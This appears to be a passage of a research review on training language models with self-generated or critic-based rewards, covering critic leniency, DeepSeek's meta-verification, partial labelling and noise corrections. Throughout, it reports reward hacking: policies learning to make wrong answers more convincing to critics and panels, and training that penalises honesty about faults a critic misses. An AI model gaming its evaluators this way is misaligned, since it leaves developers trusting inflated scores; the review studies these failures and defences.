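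Zhou checked whether the critic had become more lenient by having the untrained critic judge the wrong answers from before and after training on 128 problems. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The newly accepted ones were shorter on average and clearly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. When he kept the training method but used the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed the same, so the problem came from the critic's verdicts.

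Zhou also derives an upper limit for the gap:

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

This prediction can't fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, though he presents it as testable. The experiments do show how close the gap comes to the limit.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reasoning switched off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
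| Variants of school problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

When a model's own verdict is the only reward, training can teach it to make wrong answers more convincing. This danger is greatest on tasks the model mostly fails, because it gives more wrong answers there. Those are often the tasks where a developer would most like it to improve.

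### A panel that accepted the same mistakes

Training a model to satisfy one critic also made its wrong answers more likely to mislead other critics. Zhou showed the answers to models that had taken no part in the training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers written before training and 57% of those written after. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B.

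He then combined the original critic with the Llama and Gemma models in a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, compared with the 47% expected if the critics' errors had been independent. Over the three runs, it accepted 65% on average.

Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three critics at once, but its true accuracy didn't change. The panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

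Zhou gives a mathematical reason why other voting rules wouldn't solve this. Suppose each critic is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Then, under any rule where an extra approval never counts against an answer, looking more plausible never lowers a wrong answer's chance of passing. No such rule can reject an answer that every critic accepts, unless it rejects every answer. A panel helps only if at least one critic checks something other than plausibility.

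### Making the critic answer first

Zhou told the critic to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the critic to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's. The critic now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the policy's answer the whole time. That is roughly one mistake, since the test included only about 90 wrong answers. In a larger test on all 1,319 problems, the critic solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

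A critic that solves the problem itself and compares final answers accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. A wrong solution, however well written, gets no reward if its final number differs from the critic's.

As a training reward, these independent verdicts accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The change prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

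Self-judging is attractive partly because the critic only has to check a solution. Making the critic commit to its own solution first gives up that advantage, because it must also solve the problem. Zhou tested this method in a coding experiment where a critic chose one of 16 programs for each task, and measured the gap between the critic's approval rate and the share of chosen programs that passed the tests. The method reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which usually solved the tasks incorrectly.

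The study has a single author and is limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, and its main results come from school mathematics with reasoning suppressed. In the coding experiment, the policy could reason normally and the gap was still large, but that experiment tested selection without training. When Zhou repeated the full loop with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

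The effect of answering first may also come partly from having more room to calculate. The ordinary critic could write only 256 tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates. In the Gemma experiment, the critic that solved the problems itself could write 2,048 tokens and had its reasoning mode switched on.

### Self-judging that held up

Other experiments show that a model can learn from its own judgement when answers are easy to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 24 with 7 × 3 + 5 − 2. A frozen copy of the model served as the critic and saw only the final expression, so the model being trained couldn't sway it with explanations.

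The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the critic. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its reward rose while its true performance suffered. The most explicit instructions stayed reliable throughout training, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the solutions. But the researchers needed that program to find out which instructions worked, because all four had looked reliable early in training.

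Simonds and colleagues also had the model judge its own solutions to integration problems. The critic accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The policy still improved, as the J analysis predicts for a critic with a J of about 0.8. In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems, and it scored 43% on a qualifying exam for an integration contest at MIT. The researchers report this as an 8% improvement, which is a modest gain on an exam with only 20 problems.

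GPT-4o scored 42% on the same exam, but a policy trained with it as the critic rose from 50% to 67%. A critic can therefore be useful on problems that it solves less often than the policy does. Checking an integral by differentiating it, for example, is much easier than finding it. If GPT-4o had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected many correct solutions.

### Should the critic change with the policy?

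The few direct comparisons between frozen critics and critics that change with the policy disagree about which works better.

Shafayat and colleagues took the majority labels from the untrained model and kept them for the whole run. Training was much more stable than with labels from the changing policy, and the model became about as accurate. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) directly compared a fixed critic with a moving one. Llama-3-8B described what its own answers lacked, and the reward was higher the more closely this description resembled the answer. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the original model. The policy trained with the fixed critic won 52.0% of its comparisons and the one trained with the moving critic won 51.3%, but the results were not statistically significant. Stranges and Yang had hypothesized that the moving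 critic would make training less stable.

Gupta and Joshi found the opposite in an experiment that rewarded a model for certainty about its own text. The policy began to exploit the reward near step 100 when a frozen model measured certainty, but training stayed stable for 150 steps when the current model measured it. In longer runs by other researchers, rewarding the current model's certainty also led to collapse.

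These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers froze different things. Shafayat and colleagues froze a list of answers. Some were wrong, but nothing the policy wrote could change them, so they worked like an imperfect answer key. A frozen model that reads each new answer always applies the same standard, but the policy can still learn which kinds of text score well. Zhou's critic solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, so that answer can't affect the critic's solution. A critic is harder to exploit if the policy can influence the verdict only through its final answer, whether or not the critic changes during training.

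### When random rewards raise scores

When a model generates its own reward, improvements are hard to interpret because some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, although most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Gupta and Joshi present three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggest that the cause is the limit on how far a training step can shift a probability. The changes produced by random rewards should cancel out on average, but the limit may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which seems to suit these problems, so strengthening that habit could raise its score even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

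Another group suspects that the test was already in the model's training data, because the model could complete many of the problems from memory. If so, training with random rewards might bring out memorised solutions.

A third group disputes the first explanation because it calculated that the limit's effect is too small. It also found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, and attributes these gains to how strong a model is before training. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the three groups used different models, instructions and limits.

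A higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned anything from its own verdicts. The TTRL results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME are especially uncertain, since the model may have seen both tests. Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence, because that model could complete few of the problems from memory. A training run with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on the verdicts. Most results are open to this doubt, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

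### How this differs from model collapse

Shafayat and colleagues call the failure of their loop "model collapse", but researchers usually use this term for what happens when developers train a model to imitate text that earlier models wrote, then train the next model on that model's text, and so on. This can happen without a critic or reward. Rare content disappears because each generation learns from a limited sample. If a model produces a certain fact in 1% of its texts, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that learns only from that sample may never produce it.

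The reward in the majority-vote loop favours some answers over others, including answers that were rare at the start, so the policy does more than copy a sample of its earlier text. It collapses because training successfully optimises the wrong quantity, and the reward rises during the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings about recycled data apply to this kind of training.

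The two processes can occur together, for instance when a model is trained to imitate answers it has accepted itself. Both make the output less varied, but they call for different remedies. If recycled data is the cause, developers can mix in human-written text or use a critic to filter out bad samples. If the critic's verdicts are the cause, filtering with the same critic repeats the error. Adding human text may slow the drift, but a policy that gives the same answer to every question would still earn the highest majority-vote reward.

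## Can a critic be trained to keep pace with the model it grades?

A critic tends to miss more errors as the model it grades improves. Developers can retrain the critic along with that model, but they then need correct verdicts on the model's newest answers, which are also the hardest to judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek approached this problem for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Such proofs often have no final number to compare with an answer key. Models trained to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

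### Learning to match the experts' scores

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

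The critic saw the problem, the proof and the scoring criteria, but no reference solution. It had to describe the faults it found and then give a score. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for coming close to the experts:

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − experts' score|

If the experts gave a proof 0, a critic that gives it 0.5 earns 0.5, and a critic that gives it 1 earns nothing.

A critic can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 7, but the critic misses this and objects to step 3, which is correct. If it scores the proof 0, it still agrees with the experts and earns the full reward. A policy that revised its proof on this advice would change the wrong step. The critic may also have based its score on some surface feature, which could stop predicting errors once the policy writes differently.

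DeepSeek's remedy was *meta-verification*, a check of whether the faults a critic reports are real and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the critic's analyses. An analysis received 0 if all the faults it reported were unfounded and 0.5 if only some were real. It received 1 if all were real, the wording was accurate and the score fitted the faults. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its rating became part of the critic's reward:

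critic's reward = format · score reward · meta-verifier's rating

The format term is 1 if the critic followed the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a critic that gives a correct score but lists only invented faults now receives zero reward.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic was trained to raise these ratings, so the increase is weak evidence that its analyses became more truthful. Its accuracy against the experts' scores, a more independent measure, stayed the same. Meta-verification thus seems to have improved the critic's reasons without making its verdicts more accurate.

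### Why it pays to admit an error

DeepSeek then used the critic's score as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The policy writes a proof, lists its faults and scores it. The critic scores the proof too, and also rates the policy's analysis by meta-verification. For a response in the right format,

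self-assessment reward = (1 − |policy's score − critic's score|) · rating of the analysis

total reward = 0.76 · critic's score + 0.24 · self-assessment reward

The rules for meta-verification treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, so it can receive a rating of 1. The formulas then give these rewards:

| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's assessment of its own proof | Total reward |
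|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Minor error, accurately described | 0.62 |
| 0 | Correct | 0.00 |
| 0 | Fatally flawed, accurately described | 0.24 |

When a proof fails, the policy gets 0.24 more reward for admitting the error than for claiming success. A correct proof gets far more reward than either, so the policy has no incentive to fail and admit it. It does best by finding and fixing the error before it finishes.

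The policy earns the most reward by giving its best guess, though, and gets no credit for expressing doubt. Suppose the critic has a 60% chance of giving a proof a score of 1 and a 40% chance of giving it 0. Claiming a full score then earns an average self-assessment reward of 0.6, and admitting failure earns at most 0.4. The policy should therefore claim success whenever approval is more likely than rejection.

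The table's second row also covers proofs with a real fault that the critic missed. The policy loses 0.24 by describing such a fault, so training rewards honesty only about errors that the critic can detect and penalises honesty about the rest.

### Labels without human graders

DeepSeek alternated between improving the critic and improving the policy. Each new policy started from the critic's weights, and from the second round on, each new critic started from a model that had learned both roles. Every round needed scores for new and harder proofs. At first, mathematicians graded the proofs, and the researchers sped this up by showing them several of the critic's analyses of each proof. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians.

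The critic writes many independent analyses of each proof. Any analysis that reports a fault goes through several meta-verification checks and counts as valid if a majority confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

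Suppose the critic writes eight analyses of a proof, five with a score of 1 and three with a score of 0. Each of the three gets five checks, and the procedure labels the proof 0 if the checks confirm the faults reported in at least two of them. If the checks confirm only one analysis, the proof is a doubtful case, and if they confirm none, the label is 1.

Shao and colleagues don't give the numbers they used, but the same example can show where the procedure is strong. Assume that an analysis finds a certain real fault 30% of the time, and that an analysis that finds no real fault invents one 20% of the time. Each check confirms 80% of real faults and 20% of invented ones. All errors are independent, and every reported fault leads to a score of 0. A majority of five checks then confirms 94% of real faults but only 6% of invented ones, with these results:

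| Proof | Label 0 | Doubtful | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4% | 8.5% | 91.1% |
| Flawed, and each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the fault | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Flawed, and no analysis ever finds the fault | 0.4% | 8.5% | 91.1% |

Without the meta-verification checks, half of the correct proofs would get a label of 0, because two of the eight analyses would often report a nonexistent fault. The checks nearly eliminate this error. Running more analyses would reduce the 6% in the second row. But neither the checks nor more analyses help in the third row, where the procedure can't distinguish the flawed proof from a correct one.

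If a proof is wrongly labelled 1, the next critic gets a score reward of zero when it finds the fault and scores the proof 0, so it learns to overlook the fault. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in their quality checks, but they don't report how often the two differed.

### What the experts graded and what the critic graded

The published results come from two kinds of graders.

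| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems solved, partial credit for one more | Mathematicians |
| Putnam university competition 2024 | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Mathematicians |
| 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, at the level of a Chinese high-school contest | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | DeepSeek's critic |
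| 31 problems proposed for the IMO 2024 | Scores rose as the policy revised its proofs up to seven times | DeepSeek's critic |

For the contests, a single model wrote 64 initial proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of its analyses. The mathematicians graded only the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

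These results support the claim that a model can use its own trained judgement to find and select valid proofs at this level. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, and those proofs passed all 64 analyses. On the other four, it typically identified real faults in its own work, but four failures are too few to estimate the critic's false positive rate. The researchers report no training run with a fixed critic, so the results don't show how much retraining the critic contributed.

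Comparing DeepSeek's policy with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on this critic's grades is unfair, because DeepSeek trained its policy to satisfy the critic and OpenAI and Google did not. The rising scores during revision show only that the policy learned to anticipate the critic's objections and remove them. That probably improved the proofs as well, but Zhou's experiment showed that a critic's pass rate can rise without any gain in accuracy.

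### Does the critic's critic need a critic?

The meta-verifier is also an AI model and can be wrong. DeepSeek's system relies on people to avoid needing an endless series of checkers. Mathematicians scored the proofs used to train the critic and the analyses used to train the meta-verifier.

The chain can be short because each task is easier than the one before. A critic judging a proof has to search every step for errors, while a meta-verifier checking the report "step 7 divides by x, but x can be zero" only has to examine that step. The generation-verification gap therefore also exists between finding a fault and confirming it. Shao and colleagues say that models need fewer examples to learn the meta-verifier's task.

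This advantage exists only when the critic reports a fault. If the critic says the proof has no faults, there is no particular step to check, and the meta-verifier has to judge the whole proof again. DeepSeek avoids that work by instructing its meta-verifier to accept any analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors.

Meta-verification therefore mainly prevents the critic from rejecting correct proofs. It does nothing about wrong proofs that every analysis accepts, which are the errors a policy can learn to exploit. Mathematicians could catch some of these errors while they still scored the newest proofs. In the last two rounds, the system relied on what it had learned from their earlier judgements of weaker policies' proofs. The regress therefore ends in human verdicts that gradually become out of date.

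### Checking a proof in parts

A different way of reading a proof might reveal faults that repeated analyses of the whole proof miss. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that even Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the IMO 2025, was only 50% accurate at grading IMO proofs. They argue that Lean proofs are easy to check partly because each consists of separate units with explicit premises and conclusions, and they apply this structure to proofs in ordinary language.

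An AI model first rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The format records which modules rely on which others and forbids circular dependencies. The model then examines one module at a time, assuming the results that module relies on are correct. A final step collects the objections and identifies the serious ones.

In one Olympiad proof, an early result established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later argument used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader can easily miss the difference in a long proof, but it stands out when the two statements appear side by side in one module.

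Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with asking the same model to judge the whole text. On 200 solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the modular method found more of the known errors than the whole-text method but still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs.

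The most detailed test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which human referees had found 24 errors. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the modular method and 54% when it judged whole proofs, and the share of false alarms was nearly the same for both. Further runs raised the modular method's figure to 71% but hardly changed the figure for whole proofs.

DeepSeek's automatic labels depend on additional analyses to find what earlier ones missed, but in the referee test, repeated readings of the whole proof found almost nothing new. Most of the missed errors were therefore like the third row of the labelling example, where further analyses don't help. The test is small and used a different model, so it doesn't give an error rate for DeepSeek's critic, but it shows that the assumption of independent errors can fail badly. Changing the form of the proof seems to help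 find some of the errors that repeated readings all miss.

The method adds a risk, because the model may change the proof while rewriting it. If it fills a gap in the original, the critic will approve an argument the policy never made. An optional step compares the two versions and corrects differences, but this step also relies on an AI model. Barkallah and colleagues tested the method only on existing proofs. If the method were used to provide a training reward, a policy might learn to write proofs whose faults disappear in the rewriting.

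### Critics that learn from checkable tasks

If a program can check the answers to a task, developers can label the policy's newest answers without mathematicians or repeated critiques. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this to keep a critic up to date while training its model K2, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). On open-ended requests such as creative writing, K2 generated several answers and ranked them by comparing pairs, using rubrics that covered general values, known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators' instructions for particular kinds of request.

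K2 first learned to judge from collections of preference data. During reinforcement learning, it also worked on tasks with checkable results, and Moonshot continuously updated the critic with the policy's latest answers to them. The labels for these answers stay current because a program checks whatever the current policy writes. But they cover only the checkable tasks, so results from mathematics problems won't correct a critic that starts to favor flowery prose.

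The report says this training improves the critic's judgement on subjective tasks, but it describes no comparison with a critic that didn't receive the updates. K2 did well on open-ended tests, and in July 2025 it ranked first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. But these votes measure the finished model, which also depends on its data, size and the rest of its training.

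Other researchers use checkable results to train the critic's advice as well as its verdicts. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic of web pages that receives only the requirements and the source code. A browser runs each page to determine which requirements it meets, and the training uses this result only to calculate the critic's reward. The critic first learns to identify unmet requirements, and then also earns a reward when its advice leads to a better page. This order makes sense because a capable policy may repair a page despite useless advice, and the critic would get credit for the repair.

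A checkable result can also limit the influence of a critic that comes from the policy itself. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to reason about sound. A copy of the policy, refreshed only periodically, compares the reasoning in each answer with the reasoning in the others. The total reward is the reward for a correct result plus the share of comparisons won, with a draw counting as half a win. If a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the critic can never give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a correct one, because a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets 1 point, the same as a correct answer that loses every comparison.

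*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) removed the reward for correct results in one experiment. The model wrote and updated its own rubrics for good reasoning, and these alone determined the reward. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks still rose steadily. With random rewards, accuracy didn't improve and dropped suddenly at around 200 steps, so the gain must have come from the content of the rubrics.

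### Does the skill carry over to open-ended tasks?

Moonshot's approach assumes that a critic trained on checkable tasks also becomes a better judge of essays and advice. Some skills could plausibly carry over, such as reading closely or noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. But the critic learns little from checkable tasks about which of two sound answers a person would find more useful.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studied the policy instead of the critic, varying the training tasks and the source of the reward separately. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Open-ended answers improved substantially only with a reward model, and they improved more when the training requests were more open-ended. With a checker, gains on open-ended answers levelled off whatever the requests were.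 The pattern held for several models and judges. A critic trained on checkable results may also learn only a limited amount about open-ended quality, but the study didn't measure how accurate any critic became.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes another method for training critics, which rewards a critic when its critiques resemble those written by people. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that the method could help with mathematical proofs but may not transfer directly to fully open-ended tasks, where neither human critiques nor checkable results are available. It also warns, again without measurements, that critiques collected from one population may be a poor guide to the preferences of another.

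Developers can instead train the critic directly on open-ended tasks, using an AI judge because these tasks have no ground truth. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether a larger critic gives more useful advice. Its critiques received higher ratings, but the policy's revisions were hardly better on average. A larger policy gained more from the same critique. The researchers concluded that a critic has to fit the policy it advises.

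They therefore had an AI judge compare the original answer, the critique and the revision. The critic earned a high reward if it had identified a real weakness, the policy had followed its advice and that weakness had improved. The policy then learned to prefer the successful revisions to its original answers, and the cycle repeated. A critic with 8 billion weights trained this way gave better results than an untrained one with 120 billion, and retraining the smaller critic as the policy changed improved the results further. The policy, Qwen3-8B, raised its score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, from 72.33 to 76.72. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When the Critic Falls Behind* that updated criteria helped an AI agent on unseen tasks, though they changed the software around the model and not its weights.

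Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a critic of writing can adapt to a changing policy. But an AI judge decided what counted as a real weakness, whereas the chain of critics for DeepSeek's proofs ended with people. If that judge favors a certain style, training rewards the critic for recommending it and the policy for adopting it. Automatic evaluators also scored the finished answers, and they might favor the same style.

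A direct test of transfer would need two critics that differ only in whether they trained on checkable tasks. People with enough time would judge essays or advice from the current policy, and researchers would compare each critic's verdicts with theirs.

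## How much outside checking keeps a loop on course?

Every remedy for a faulty critic needs some verdicts from outside the loop, and these take money, time or computing power. How many a developer needs depends on the kind of error, because a safeguard that stops one kind may do nothing against another. A safeguard that works on stored answers may also fail in a training run, where the policy can find weaknesses that no stored answer reveals. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

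### One proof attempt for eight answers

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added one outside check per problem to majority-vote training. The policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate. An automatic system translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the candidate earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

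The researchers trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding, following instructions and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| AI critic | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Lean check on the majority answer | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
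| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

Checking answers with Lean worked about as well as checking them against the true answers, although roughly 15% of the answers Lean accepted were wrong, compared with 24% for the AI critic.

A failed proof doesn't show that the candidate is wrong. If all eight answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the problem, and the averages fall by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues instead set the candidate aside and reward the other answers for agreeing with each other. Suppose four answers match the candidate, three share a second result and one matches no other. With the experiments' settings, each answer matching the candidate gets a GRPO score of about −0.02, each answer with the second result gets about +0.84, and the lone answer gets about −2.42. This is in effect a second majority vote with no outside check, and it penalises a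 lone answer heavily even if it is correct.

The researchers also tried rewarding the majority answer even when the proof failed, and the averages dropped to 28.26, 30.55 and 34.16. They conclude that rewarding an unproven majority is harmful. But by their formula, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, so it should be identical to plain majority voting, which scored up to 7.3 points higher. If the formula matches the code, two runs of the same method can differ by that much, perhaps because one collapsed and the other didn't. The Lean check's advantage over majority voting, 0.9 to 2.8 points, is therefore less certain than it looks in the table.

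### Labels for one problem in five

*When Self-Belief Misleads* tests whether a developer can save money by buying correct answers for only 20% of the training problems. The researchers trained on the DAPO problems and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
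| True answers for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True answers for a selected 20%, doubtful problems dropped | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| True answers for all problems | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

True answers prevented the collapse of majority-vote training when two small neural networks selected which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random. The networks use information such as the length of the policy's answers and how those answers split between different results. The first network predicts whether the majority answer is right. If it probably is, training uses it as the label, giving it less weight when the prediction is less certain. For each remaining problem, the second network predicts how much a true answer would change the GRPO scores. The developer buys true answers for the problems with the largest predicted changes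 and drops the others.

For example, suppose five of eight answers share a wrong result, two are correct and one has a different wrong result. The majority label gives the five matching answers a score of +0.77 each and the correct ones −1.29. The true label gives the correct answers +1.73 and all the others −0.58, so training favors the correct answers instead. If none of the eight answers is correct, the true label sets every score to zero. It is less useful in that case because it stops training from reinforcing the wrong majority answer but can't reinforce a correct one.

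Selection explains only part of the advantage, because the method also drops doubtful problems and the random version doesn't. When the researchers trained the random version on its labelled problems alone, it did better than when they also used the other 80% with majority labels. A version that used the answer key to pick the most valuable labels, but kept majority labels for everything else, reached only 34.95 on the 4-billion-weight model.

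The researchers varied the number of labels only for the smallest model. It did as well with true answers for 40% of the problems as with true answers for all of them.

An inaccurate outside check can also help if it only shifts a majority vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool-based check for which only 25% to 39% of the answers it confirmed were correct. Training that gave confirmed answers more weight in the majority vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same check to filter answers made the results worse.

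### How often training needs a trusted checker

Egashira and colleagues varied the frequency of outside checks. They again used the decimal sums and the checkers with planted faults, but replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. For faults that had made accuracy level off too early, one correct step in ten was mostly enough to keep accuracy rising, though more slowly than with a correct checker throughout. For the fault that had ruined the models, occasional correct steps only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing it took a correct checker on every second step.

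The models usually kept using the trigger even when their accuracy recovered. Once every answer contains the trigger, the models learn only from steps with correct checks, so they would stop learning if those checks stopped. With one such step in ten, a run of 500 steps contains only 50, which explains the delay.

A simple calculation suggests why a destructive fault needs so many more checks. Suppose a faulty step pushes the policy away from correct answers h times as strongly as a correct step pushes it towards them. The policy then makes progress only if

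share of correct steps > h ÷ (1 + h)

If the faulty steps do nothing, h is 0 and any share of correct steps is enough, though learning is slow. If they push in the wrong direction with full strength, h is 1 and more than half of the steps must be correct. In a real run, h changes as the trigger spreads, so a developer can't work out the required share in advance.

In this experiment the correct checker was a program that adds numbers, so it needed almost no compute. In a run as large as R1-Zero's, checking every second step would take about 2.7 million trusted verdicts, too many for people to give.

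### Correcting for a known error rate

If a checker's errors are random and a developer knows how frequent they are, a formula can cancel their average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two versions. The *backward correction* replaces each verdict, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) ÷ J

For the critic that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the reward is now (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 1.17 for an accepted answer and −0.5 for a rejected one. Correct answers average a reward of 1 and wrong answers average 0, as with a perfect checker. But individual rewards vary more, especially if J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is small. For a critic that accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, the two rewards would be 5.5 and −4.5.

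The *forward correction* avoids this problem and needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by that rate, here 0.1, and the update for a rejected answer by the rate minus 1, here −0.9. The average multiplier is 0 for correct answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

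A developer can estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small AI model check a sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule accepts 450 answers and rejects 550, and the model finds 5 correct answers in a random 10% of the rejected ones. That suggests the rule rejected about 50 of 500 correct answers, a false negative rate of about 10%. This assumes that the small model is right and that the rule accepted no wrong answers.

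In GRPO, the corrected values have to skip the usual score calculation, which would turn them back into the uncorrected scores. Random errors with a positive J don't change the average direction of learning, so the correction mostly restores the strength of learning. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

Both corrections helped in training runs with the kinds of errors they were designed for. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers' errors, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, and up to 6.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with reward models. Nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable error.

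The method fails when wrong labels match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with an answer key in which half the answers were such mistakes. The forward correction and four other modified algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO and more than 3% worse than training on correct labels. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

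The reason is that both formulas treat all questions alike. An error rate averaged over the whole dataset doesn't show which questions have the wrong key. Both formulas still favour an accepted answer over a rejected one, so if the key lists the model's most common mistake, training moves the model towards it. Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation loop in which the model easily earns rewards for mistakes it already makes and doesn't explore correct reasoning.

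Repairing the labels themselves did help. Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 database-query tasks by hand, with one researcher proposing each correction and another checking it. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The errors in the original labels were ordinary human ones, and the repair was small enough for a few people to do.

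### Repairing the critic

A developer can also look for a critic's weaknesses and retrain the critic to correct them. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for short texts that a critic wrongly approved, then retrained it to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few runs with very high counts account for much of the original average. Eight runs on two datasets had collapsed with the original critic, and none of them collapsed with the retrained one.

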